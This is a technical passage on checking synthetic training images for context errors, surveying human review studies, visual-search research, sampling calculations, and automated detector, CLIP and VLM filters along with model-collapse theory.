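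If a generated picture contains a skier that the prompt didn't request, a reviewer can reject the picture to keep the skier out of the training set. The reviewer can instead add the label "person", which makes the labels accurate but leaves the set skewed.

### How practitioners check synthetic data

Between May and August 2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 generative AI developers and 10 responsible AI specialists from 14 organizations in the United States for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). All but three of the developers worked mainly with text, so the study is more informative about review in general than about the review of images.

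The most common method was to look through some of the data by hand, which the developers called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One developer did this every few weeks. They described the work as subjective because it relied on intuition, and they found it hard to stay consistent when several team members took turns. They also had trouble defining good data. Most wanted it to be diverse and natural, but some ended up measuring diversity by counting the examples that were not duplicates, so a thousand ski pictures would count as diverse if each showed a different skier.

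Review was a bottleneck because people checked the data by hand, while generators produced it at scale. Companies also prioritized generation over review, and one developer said that people didn't want to check the data because everything was urgent. Some data needed an expert to review it, so a developer in medical imaging worked with a resident doctor to judge whether generated images showed the subtle signs of a disease.

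Looking at many examples together can reveal a fault in the dataset as a whole. One developer asked a model for responses reflecting various cultural identities and found that they were all about tacos. A single example in the instructions had mentioned Mexican food, and the model had copied it in every response. A reviewer who saw only one of these responses might have found nothing wrong.

A skew this extreme is easy to notice, but a small spot check misses most others. If 2% of pictures contain a floating object, a random sample of 20 has a two-in-three chance of containing none. If 98.7% of ski pictures show a person, as in COCO-Stuff, all 20 pictures in a sample will show one about 77% of the time. The same result occurs 12% of the time when the share is 90%, so it hardly helps to tell a moderate skew from an extreme one.

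Few developers used other methods. Some had experts review a small sample or trained a model on a small synthetic set to see whether the data helped. One team relied on the generating model's confidence in its own output, and the developer who described this pointed out that it was circular.

### X-rays that experts could not tell apart

Medical researchers have reviewed generated images more formally. Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, trained a diffusion model on 4,963 side-view X-rays of the neck and generated 27,000 new ones. They checked these by hand and removed those with impossible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine. This left 20,063, so reviewers found obvious faults in about a quarter of the generated X-rays. They acknowledge that some faulty images may remain.

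A separate test used 150 generated X-rays that had passed the same kind of screen and 50 real ones. Eight experts (six neuroradiologists and two spine surgeons) each saw 50 sets of four X-rays and tried to pick out the one real X-ray in each set. They succeeded 29.0% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. They also rated realism from 1 to 4. The real X-rays averaged 3.32, and the averages for the three versions of the generator ranged from 3.23 to 3.32.

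With 400 judgments, the 29% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the experts may have been guessing. But they would also score about 29% if they ruled out one generated X-ray in half of the sets and otherwise guessed. The experts were co-authors, although they did not know which X-rays were real. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, which could hide small flaws.

Even a perfect result would not show that the X-rays are fit for training. A generator that copied its training images would pass this test but add nothing new. Barr and colleagues looked for copies among the 100 most similar pairs of real and generated X-rays and found no obvious ones. A set of realistic, original X-rays can still contain too few cases of a disease. Barr and colleagues say future work should measure whether abnormal anatomy is as common in the generated X-rays as in real ones. Their manual screen could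 worsen any shortage, because a reviewer who removes images with strange anatomy may also remove examples of rare conditions that a diagnostic network needs to learn.

Barr and colleagues leave the training experiment to later work. They plan to compare networks trained on generated X-rays, alone and mixed with real ones, with networks trained only on real X-rays. When such an experiment was done with everyday objects, realism predicted the result poorly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues got their best synthetic training set from the oldest of thirteen generators.

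### Questions that invite a yes

A reviewer's answer also depends on the question. For ImageNet, researchers searched the web for photographs of each category and showed workers a grid of the results. The workers selected every picture that contained an object from that category. They did not know the other categories and were told to ignore other objects.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated this task with 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They also asked workers about other plausible labels, drawn from the guesses of ten networks. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

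More than a fifth of the pictures contain objects from several categories, so workers were sometimes right to accept more than one label. But they often accepted several, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object. They accepted far fewer when they had to choose among the labels side by side. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the original workers probably could not correct many mistakes in the web search results.

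Much of this confusion is between similar categories, such as breeds of terrier, and people are unlikely to confuse a skier with an empty slope. A more serious problem for detecting context errors is that "Does this picture contain skis?" has the same correct answer with or without a skier. Workers who follow the instruction to ignore other objects therefore don't prevent a skewed set of images.

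Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of ImageNet categories that consistently appear together, such as the pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) and the military uniform. When people considered the uniform the main object, networks still tended to give the official label, "pickelhaube". The researchers think the networks had probably learned that uniforms are common in pictures with this label. This shortcut would remain even if every one of those labels were correct.

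*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a better way to ask reviewers about labels. Five people looked at each picture and answered yes, no or maybe to each of up to eight possible labels, saying yes or no only if they were 95% sure. To save work, the researchers skipped the roughly half of the 50,000 pictures for which all their networks agreed with the original label. This is a sensible way to find wrong labels, but it would miss any that all the networks agreed with because of the same misleading background.

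### People looking for faults in generated pictures

Reviewers of generated pictures have also worked from a program's suggestions. For *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images*, Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025) built a program based on GPT-4o that looked for things that make no sense, such as two heavy pipes balanced on a man's shoulder with nothing holding them. It proposed 174,872 faults in 21,539 pictures, or about eight per picture. Trained annotators then marked each description as accepted, rejected or unsure, and accepted an average of 5.9 per picture.

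The annotators may have accepted too many faults, because they too had to judge one proposed answer at a time. They also had no way to add a fault that the program had missed. The result could equally mean that people overlook many faults when nobody points them out. The set includes 9,911 Midjourney pictures that people had already checked by hand for authenticity, and the annotators still accepted about six faults in each. Tan and colleagues did not ask anyone to find faults without suggestions, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

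In a much larger experiment, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) had 50,444 people try to tell generated pictures from photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports 749,828 judgments on 450 generated pictures and 149 photographs. Accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, what kinds of flaws it had and how long people could look at it. The paper also lists typical flaws, including objects that could not work and scenes that violate physics. The guide *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) mentions floating objects and shows a mirror that is useless because a bed blocks it.

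Recognizing that a picture is generated is a different task from finding a context error in it. Someone can tell that a picture is generated from its plastic-looking skin without noticing a floating skateboard. A skier the prompt didn't ask for may look completely real, and a reviewer can only recognize that mistake by reading the prompt.

There seems to be no published test of how often people notice context faults in generated pictures. Such a test would mix correct pictures with ones that have known faults, such as missing objects or unrequested companion objects, and reviewers would have to find the faults without hints. People can make context errors too. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, participants who saw pictures for a fifth of a second did worse when an object was on the wrong background. Reviewers usually have more time, so they may be less susceptible.

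### Why people miss rare faults

Experiments on visual search offer indirect evidence about how many faults reviewers miss. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of these misses come from answering too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

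| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers had noticed many of the tools but pressed "absent" out of habit. They took less than three seconds on average to respond, so such slips are probably less common in slower work. But a back button would be an easy safeguard to add when people review generated pictures quickly.

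*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say "present", so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell displays with a target from those without one does not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

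The effect was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Reviewers of training pictures rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how many faults they miss. The average may also be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that some weaker results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items without feedback. As one category became rare, they began putting more borderline items in it. A reviewer who rarely sees a real fault could therefore start rejecting pictures that are merely odd.

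Particular kinds of fault can be extremely rare even if faults in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game did not assign items to these groups at random, so the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

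Adding known targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and showed the correct answer after each one. Either half or all of the added displays contained a T, depending on the student. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms increased in an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets.

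In another experiment, the students looked for either of two letters. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays, so showing reviewers extra images of floating skateboards is unlikely to help them find unrequested people. Becker and colleagues also note that studies disagree about whether having two people search reduces the problem.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which is a reason to keep review sessions short.

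### How many faults remain after review

The effect of a review depends on how common the faults are, how many of them reviewers catch and how many good pictures they reject by mistake. If *f* is the share of faulty pictures, *c* the share of these that reviewers catch and *r* the share of good pictures that they reject, then

faulty share after review = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)]

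Suppose that 30% of the pictures contain an unwanted companion, and that reviewers catch 90% of these and wrongly reject 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pictures, they accept 30 of the 300 faulty ones and 665 of the 700 good ones, so 4.3% of the 695 accepted pictures are faulty. The table also gives the result for other invented rates, with 5% of good pictures rejected in every case.

| Faulty before review | Faults caught | Pictures kept | Faulty after review |
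|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 69.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 75.5% | 11.9% |
| 2% | 90% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 70% | 93.7% | 0.6% |

Missing 30% of faults does much more damage when faults are common. When they are rare, the good pictures reviewers throw away may matter more. In the third row, for example, reviewers remove 18 faulty pictures and 49 good ones out of every 1,000.

Wrongly rejecting correct images could also bring back the bias toward ordinary combinations of objects and settings. Suppose half the images in a set show ordinary combinations and half show unusual ones, all of them correct. If reviewers reject 5% of the ordinary images and 20% of the unusual ones, because a microwave in a garden looks like a mistake, the ordinary share rises from 50% to 54%. Reviewers therefore need to know which unusual combinations the set should contain.

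A second review of the accepted pictures would reduce the 4.3% to about 0.5% if the second reviewer also caught 90% of the faults and wrongly rejected 5% of the good pictures. That is probably too optimistic, because faults the first reviewer missed are likely to be hard to see, and the second reviewer will encounter faults less often. The figure would be 1.4% if the second reviewer caught only 70% of the faults.

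### Counting combinations in a sample

Reviewing every picture for faults does not guarantee a balanced set, even if the prompts were balanced. Suppose someone requests 1,000 pictures of skis with a person and 1,000 without, and the generator adds a person to 30% of the second group. The set then has 1,300 pictures with a person and 700 without, so 65% show one. A review with the same error rates as before leaves 980 with a person and 665 without. The share with a person falls to 60% but stays above the planned 50% because most of the rejected pictures were meant to show skis alone. Someone has to replace those pictures to bring the set closer to balance.

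Counting the combinations takes far less work than checking every picture, because a random sample is enough. If a companion appears in a share *p* of *n* sampled pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a share of 90% in a sample of 400, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.015, or about 3 percentage points. At five seconds per picture, counting one companion in 400 pictures takes a little over half an hour. Looking at 18,000 pictures, as many as Liang and colleagues added to COCO-Stuff in their main comparison, would take 25 hours.

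The sample has to come from the pictures of one object. If 400 pictures are spread evenly over twenty objects, there are only 20 of each, and the margin grows to 13 points. Very rare exceptions also need a larger sample. If 5 of 400 ski pictures show no person, the true share of exceptions could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.9%. (For shares this small, the simple formula is no longer reliable, and these limits come from an exact calculation.)

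A companion that appears in a high share of an object's pictures can create a shortcut only if it is less common in other pictures. If 90% of the ski pictures and 9% of the others show a person, the context factor in Bayes' rule is 10. The factor drops to 1 if 90% of the others also show a person, and a person's presence then gives no evidence of skis. The check therefore needs a second sample, taken from pictures without skis.

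Sampling can also put an upper limit on the share of images with image-level faults. If a share *p* of the pictures is faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so a reviewer who finds no faults in 300 pictures can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the set is faulty. But this assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer misses 30%, as people did with the rarest tools, the limit rises to 1.4%. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty from chance but does not correct for faults that the reviewer consistently misses.

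### A possible review procedure

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for finding context errors in synthetic training images. The procedure below is inferred from the studies of reviewers and the calculations, and its numbers are starting points.

1. Before generating anything, decide how many pictures each combination should have, for example equal numbers of skis with and without a person. List the unusual settings that reviewers should accept.
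2. Generate a trial batch of about 300 pictures for each object and review all of them. If 30% have an unwanted companion, try other prompts before generating the full set, since a lower fault rate saves more work than a slightly better reviewer.
3. Have reviewers note the main objects before they see the label or prompt. Then ask specific questions, such as "Is any part of a person visible?" and "Is anything floating?", with "unsure" as a possible answer. This avoids asking them only to confirm a proposed label.
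4. Mix in pictures with known faults of every kind that matters, and show the correct answer after each. Keep sessions short and let reviewers go back. The known faults also measure how many each reviewer catches. If someone finds 90 out of 100, the margin of error is about 6 points. Remove these pictures before training.
5. Give a second reviewer the unsure cases and a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected pictures, without showing the first reviewer's answers. The rejected ones will show whether the first reviewer is throwing away unusual but correct combinations.
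6. Replace the rejected pictures and review the replacements. Then count companions in about 400 random pictures of each object and in a similar sample of other pictures. Record every common companion, not only the one that the prompts were meant to remove, because generation can introduce new pairings. If the counts miss the plan, add pictures of the combinations that are too rare.
7. Train one network with the reviewed pictures and one without them, and test both on real photographs of the object with and without its usual companion.

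The photographs in the last step should not be used to choose prompts or review rules. About 400 of each kind would keep the margin of error for each accuracy score to 5 points or less. COCO-Stuff has only nine test photographs of skis without a person, so for some objects, finding test photographs will be harder than generating training pictures.

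## Tests of automated filters for generated images

Programs can check generated pictures much faster than people can, and several research groups use them to choose training pictures. Most of these filters check each picture separately, so they would pass a thousand pictures of skiers if each one were correct. But a filter changes the balance of the set whenever it rejects some combinations of object and context more often than others. This helps if the filter rejects pictures with an unwanted accompanying object, and does harm if it tends to reject objects in unusual settings.

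### Three kinds of filter

One kind of filter uses an object detector or a segmentation model to list what is in a picture and applies a rule such as "skis but no person". It can check for several present and absent objects at once, but only for categories the model can recognize. It also repeats the model's mistakes. For example, the detector that Yang and colleagues used for COinCO missed about a third of the objects that the generator had added successfully.

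Another kind of filter measures how well a picture matches a text, usually with CLIP. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers and gives a higher score the more closely they point in the same direction. The filter keeps pictures above a threshold or, as in the work of Geng and colleagues, the best-matching 30%. This works for any text, but a single number can't show which part of the text is missing from the picture. CLIP can also give a high score to the name of an object that suits the scene but is absent, and Li and colleagues used this to find difficult questions for ORIC. The filter could therefore keep a picture of a kitchen without an oven under the label "oven" and discard a picture of an oven in a garden.

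The third kind of filter uses a VLM to answer questions about the image. The questions can cover faults that have no category name, such as a floating or cut-off object. But VLMs sometimes describe things that are not in the image, and the filter relies on them to identify correctly what is there.

### The effect of DecoupleGen's filter

Liang and colleagues ran the clearest test of a filter. They kept only the DecoupleGen pictures in which a segmentation model found the object without its usual companion. To measure the filter's effect, they trained one classifier with pictures that passed and another with the same number of pictures chosen at random from all those generated. The table gives mAP on COCO photographs.

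| Pictures added to the training photographs | Objects without their companion | Objects with their companion | 60 other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.10 | 64.80 | 72.54 |
| 18,000 chosen at random | 25.73 | 65.18 | 72.72 |
| 18,000 that passed the filter | 27.20 | 65.56 | 73.09 |

The filter raised mAP on objects without their companion by 1.47 points, which is several times the reported variation between runs and almost as much as the unfiltered pictures had raised it (1.63). mAP on the other objects rose by only 0.37 points, so most of the gain is specific to the images that the filter was meant to help with. The filter removes both pictures that lack the object and pictures that contain the companion, and the test doesn't show which removal matters more.

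Using equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered pictures makes the comparison fair, but someone who skips the filter has more pictures to train on. Having more pictures can also help, since 96,000 filtered ones raised mAP to 29.52. Liang and colleagues did not compare the filtered pictures with the full unfiltered set, so the practical benefit of filtering could be smaller than 1.47 points.

A filter also can't make unsuitable images useful, since images generated from plain prompts did not help on COCO even when they passed the same check. On NICO, Liang and colleagues used no filter because the generated images looked plausible. Without a filter, some of the images from plain prompts may have had the wrong context, which could be one reason they did not improve worst-group accuracy.

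### VLM checks in two pipelines

In *Gen-n-Val*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a VLM to check pictures of single objects on transparent backgrounds before their program pasted them into other pictures at random sizes and positions. The VLM, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, first described each picture, then judged whether it showed exactly one object of the requested kind, from a single angle, whole and fully visible, on a plain background. It kept only pictures that passed all four checks.

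Removing this check lowered the average precision of a detector tested on COCO only slightly, from 51.7 to 51.5 for boxes and from 42.9 to 42.0 for outlines. Huang, Fang and colleagues report one score for each version, so the 0.2-point drop for boxes could be due to chance. Replacing their detailed prompts with simple ones lowered the scores much more, by 2.9 points for boxes and 3.7 for outlines.

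The prompts probably mattered more than the filter because they left few unusable pictures for it to remove. With simple prompts, about 44% of the pictures were unusable. Huang, Fang and colleagues had a language model write the prompts, and had other language models criticize the results and revise its instructions. This reduced the share to about 7%.

They also checked the VLM's decisions by hand. Of 300 pictures that it had accepted, 17 (5.7%) were faulty, mostly because traces of the background remained around the object. Of 300 that it had rejected, 96 (32.0%) were usable. One of these showed an egg that the VLM had rejected as not "intact" because its shell was cracked. Huang, Fang and colleagues kept the filter strict because they consider a faulty picture more harmful than the loss of a good one. This makes sense when rejected pictures are easy to replace, but a filter that accepts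 only intact eggs also makes the training set less varied.

These figures do not show what share of the faults the VLM catches, because that share also depends on how many pictures it rejects. If the 7% included the same faults as the manual check, the VLM must have rejected only about 2% of the pictures and caught about a fifth of the faults. But the two counts probably include different faults, since the 7% covers missing, extra and wrong objects but not traces of background.

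Kupyn, Kataoka and Rupprecht (2025), in *S3OD*, generated 139,981 pictures, each with an outline of its most prominent object, to train models that find such outlines. They used three checks:

1. A separate model outlines the object in the picture and in its mirror image. The program discards the picture if the two outlines, once lined up, have less than 80% of their combined area in common.
2. A VLM, Gemma 3, looks at the outlined area and rejects it if it is noisy or broken into more than five main pieces.
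3. The same VLM looks at the picture with the outline drawn over it. It checks that there is a clear main object and that the outline covers more than 70% of it.

Together, these checks removed 6.8% of the pictures. Kupyn and colleagues say this significantly improved the dataset's quality, but their main experiments on parts of the pipeline don't vary the filter. Those experiments vary the number of generation rounds and the information used to draw the outlines. The good results of models trained on S3OD therefore don't show whether the filter helped.

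The mirror check would also miss most context errors. A mirrored picture contains the same accompanying objects as the original, so a model that relies on them will probably make the same mistake on both.

S3OD also interprets inconsistent outlines in opposite ways. If a model's outlines for a category change when the program flips or otherwise alters the test pictures, the program treats the category as difficult and generates more pictures of it. It discards a generated picture as ambiguous if the outline changes when the picture is mirrored. Either interpretation may be correct, but a model's uncertainty alone can't show whether a picture is bad or useful for training.

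### Discarding what a detector does not recognize

In *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection*, Vincent and De Schutter (2026) always treat a detector's uncertainty as a sign of a bad picture. Their program adds litter, such as bottles, tires and ropes, to real underwater photographs from five small sets of 65 to 193 photographs each. A detector trained on real photographs then looks for the added object, and the program discards the picture if the detector's confidence is below 0.5. This filter removed 11% to 25% of the pictures, with more removed where the water was murky or detection was otherwise difficult.

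Vincent and De Schutter say that the discarded pictures are typically failed or unrealistic. But a detector that depends on context can also have low confidence in a correct picture. In the Bayesian example, the probability of skis fell from 91% to about 6% without a person. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the skis with a skier and discard the same skis alone.

The removal rate would not show this problem. In the following invented example, the filter catches every faulty picture but recognizes objects less often in unusual settings.

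| Setting | Generated | Faulty and discarded | Correct but discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | 600 |

The filter removes 500 pictures, or 25%, the same as the highest rate for the litter pictures. Of these, 400 are correct, and the share of pictures with unusual settings falls from 50% to 40%. A perfect filter would also remove 25% if a quarter of the pictures were faulty, so someone has to look at the discarded pictures to see whether they are faulty.

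Vincent and De Schutter report no manual check of the discarded pictures and no comparison between detectors trained with and without the filter. The detector they used as a filter was also weak on some real photographs. Its mAP ranged from 6.4 on one test set to 45.8 on another.

Surprisingly, such a detector confidently found the added object in at least 75% of the pictures, possibly because many of the added objects were easier to see than real litter. Objects that the program pasted in or inpainted took up at least 8% of the picture's width, while some real litter took up only 1.3%. The pictures that passed the filter were still not useful for training. Detectors trained on them never scored above 2.2, even when the training set also included a quarter of the real photographs.

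Pictures made with OpenAI's DALL-E worked much better. Combined with a quarter of the real photographs, they gave higher scores than all the real photographs alone in four of the five sets. The exception was the murky site of Bistrina, where the score fell from 45.8 to 33.4. The filter may have removed too many difficult pictures there, but the drop could also be due to leaving out three quarters of the real photographs. Vincent and De Schutter suggest that the original detector already did well, which left less room for improvement.

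Feedback Guidance improved worst-group accuracy on NICO by steering the generator toward pictures a classifier was unsure about, which suggests that such pictures can be valuable. But a meaningless picture can also make a classifier uncertain, so uncertainty alone doesn't make a picture valuable.

A simple precaution would be to use a separate threshold for each combination of object and setting, which would preserve the planned balance. For example, the filter could keep the 75% of pictures with the highest confidence scores in usual settings, and the same share in unusual ones. It would still favor easy pictures within each combination, and it would keep some faulty ones if a combination had many.

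### Asking a VLM whether something is missing

VLMs have seen many more settings than small detectors have, but *MissingBench-Verified* shows that they still often report things that have been removed from an image. The researchers chose 118 photographs by hand and erased one part of an object, such as an airplane's engines, from each. They made most of the edits with an image-editing model and the rest with an eraser tool, and checked every result. They then asked ten VLMs whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

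On the original photographs, the models labeled the part visible in 93% to 98% of cases. On the edited ones, the share of correct "not visible" answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with GPT-5.2 at 57.6%. The ranking depends on how one treats the middle answer, "hard to see". Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 39.8% of the missing parts "hard to see" but only 16.1% "clearly visible", the lowest share of any model. It would therefore be more useful than its accuracy suggests in a filter that sent "hard to see" answers to a person.

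Tools for cropping and adjusting the picture raised the accuracy of the three models tested by at most 5 percentage points. In one case, a model cropped the picture correctly but described the missing part of the tail as "cropped out". With more reasoning effort, accuracy did not improve. GPT-5.2 got 66.1% right with low effort and 57.6% with the highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

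The researchers also told the models that an object detector had not found the part. Accuracy then ranged from 57.6% to 72.9%, or from 48.3% to 82.2% when they gave this information only after the model's first answer. They describe this as a simulated perfect detector, but the message also reported low confidence, so a model could reasonably have treated the result as unreliable. Even so, it seems better for a program to combine a detector's answer with a VLM's than to show the VLM the detector's answer and use the VLM's final answer.

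Dedicated object detectors did no better than the VLMs overall, but they made different mistakes. At its default threshold, OWLv2 correctly detected no part in 83.8% of the edited photographs, where the part was missing, but it found only 47.4% of the parts in the originals. With a lower threshold, it found 80.5% of the parts in the originals but correctly detected no part in only 41.5% of the edited photographs.

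These rates probably exaggerate how often a VLM would report an absent companion. The researchers argue that a bathroom without a toothbrush is easier to accept than an airplane without engines, because such bathrooms are plausible and probably occur in the training data. Skis without a person are also plausible. The photographs were also chosen to be difficult, and 118 are too few for precise rates.

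If a VLM does tend to report missing things, the effect on a filter depends on the question. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 generated pictures are correct, and that the VLM says "visible" for 95% of the things that are there and 40% of those that are not. (The numbers are invented, but the 40% is close to the average in *MissingBench-Verified*.)

| Requested picture | Filter keeps it if the VLM says | Correct pictures kept | Faulty pictures kept | Faulty share |
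|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen with a microwave | The microwave is visible | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 9.5% |
| Skis without a person | A person is not visible | 480 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 2.0% |

When the VLM checks for the requested object, its bias makes it accept kitchens without a microwave, and the next model trained on these images learns to predict a microwave from the kitchen alone. When it checks for an unwanted object that usually appears with the requested one, it accepts few faulty images but rejects 40% of the correct ones. The generator was supposed to provide these rare images, but generating more can make up the loss.

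### What theory requires of a filter

A filter with error rates like these can still be good enough for training, at least in theory. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied how good a filter must be to prevent model collapse, a decline in performance when models learn from generated data. In their mathematical model, there are two classes and a share *p* of the generated labels is wrong. The filter keeps a share φ of the correctly labeled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labeled ones. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether *p* is below the threshold

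*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

When *p* is below the threshold, a simple classifier trained on the filtered examples agrees completely with the best possible classifier, but above the threshold it learns exactly the opposite of the correct labels. This is because the filter keeps (1 − *p*)φ correct and *p*ψ wrong examples for every one generated, so most of the remaining labels are right exactly when *p* is below the threshold. The shares in the table are invented, except those in the first and last rows, which are the extreme cases.

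| Filter | Correct examples kept (φ) | Wrong examples kept (ψ) | Highest tolerable share of wrong labels (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Slightly biased VLM | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Filter that prefers the usual context | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The third row shows how a shared error can make a filter worse than no filter. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures labeled "microwave", 600 show a microwave in a garden and 400 show a kitchen without one. A filter that relies mainly on the scene might keep 30% of the garden pictures and 60% of the kitchen pictures, leaving 180 correctly labeled pictures and 240 incorrectly labeled ones. The share of correct labels would then fall from 60% to about 43%.

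The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the filter treats both classes alike and decides on each example independently, and that the inputs come from the real distribution and only the labels are generated. An image generator instead starts from the label and produces the picture. Combinations can therefore be missing even if every label is correct, and *p*\* doesn't measure that.

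Feng and colleagues tested the theory on tasks without images. In one, a network trained on 200,000 examples learned to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. A new network trained on up to 10 million of the first network's unfiltered answers did worse than the first, but training on only the accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. Filters that let some wrong answers through gave results in between, roughly in line with *p*\*.

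In the other task, the language model Llama 2 wrote news summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but using it as a filter gave results similar to choosing at random. Llama 2 was a better filter for its own summaries. Feng and colleagues think Llama 2 tends to choose examples that are easy to learn. This helped with summaries, but an image filter with the same tendency could favor objects in their usual settings. A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter, so it makes sense to measure φ and ψ on a small hand-checked sample before training. For context errors, each combination needs a separate measurement.

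A filter can also help at first and do harm later if a generator repeatedly learns from its own filtered output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ\* that relates an input *x* to an output *y*. The filter has its own approximate idea of these numbers, θ<sub>c</sub>, and accepts an example if

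|*y* − *x* · θ<sub>c</sub>| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ<sub>c</sub>

Here *r* controls how strict the filter is, and σ<sub>c</sub> allows for random noise. Yi and colleagues show that filtering makes the estimate less noisy but can pull it away from the true value. In the short run, the reduction in noise can outweigh the added bias. After many rounds, the estimate approaches θ<sub>c</sub>, whether or not θ<sub>c</sub> is correct, and a stricter filter changes only how fast this happens.

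In an invented example, the true value is 10, the first estimate is 7 and the filter's value is 11. Over many rounds, the estimate moves from 7 toward 11. It improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse, ending with an error of 1, compared with 3 at the start. The filter still helped, but stopping at 10 would have been better.

Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures, with and without a filter. With the filter, the digits became clearer and looked similar to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, while without it they became badly distorted and less varied. This shows that a filter can add information that a small training set lacks, but each digit appeared on a plain background with no other objects, so the experiment did not test for context errors.

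By analogy, if a filter is more likely to accept a picture of skis when it includes a skier, repeatedly retraining the generator on accepted pictures should shift its output toward skis with skiers. Most of the training experiments with generated images involve only one round, in which a classifier is trained on images from a generator trained on photographs. This long-run shift matters more if people keep training new generators on filtered pictures from older ones.

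### Combining filters with human review

None of the papers on the four image pipelines reports sending images to a person when checks disagree. Vincent and De Schutter introduced their filter to replace manual inspection, which they consider subjective. Gen-n-Val's manual check compared people's judgments with a filter's on the same images, but only to measure the filter's errors.

Its results suggest that checking rejected pictures by hand is sometimes worthwhile. If a filter rejects 1,000 pictures and 32% of them are usable, a person who spends five seconds on each can recover about 320 in less than an hour and a half. For ordinary pictures, it is probably cheaper to generate new ones. Checking the rejected pictures could be worth the time for a rare combination that the generator seldom gets right, such as a microwave in a garden.

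People can also usefully check images on which a detector and a VLM disagree, because the two make different mistakes. In *MissingBench-Verified*, the VLMs often reported parts that were absent, while OWLv2 at its default threshold often missed parts that were present. If the VLM reports a microwave and the detector finds none, either could be wrong, and a person can usually tell which at a glance.

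A person who reviews only the pictures on which two filters disagree will not catch errors that both filters make. Suppose each filter misses 30% of unwanted companions, and the program accepts a picture automatically when neither filter finds one. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 9% of the companions. If they fail on the same pictures, both miss 30%, and the reviewer never sees those pictures. Someone therefore also has to check a random sample of the pictures on which the filters agree, including those that both rejected. The sample needs enough pictures from each combination to show whether the filters treat unusual settings differently.
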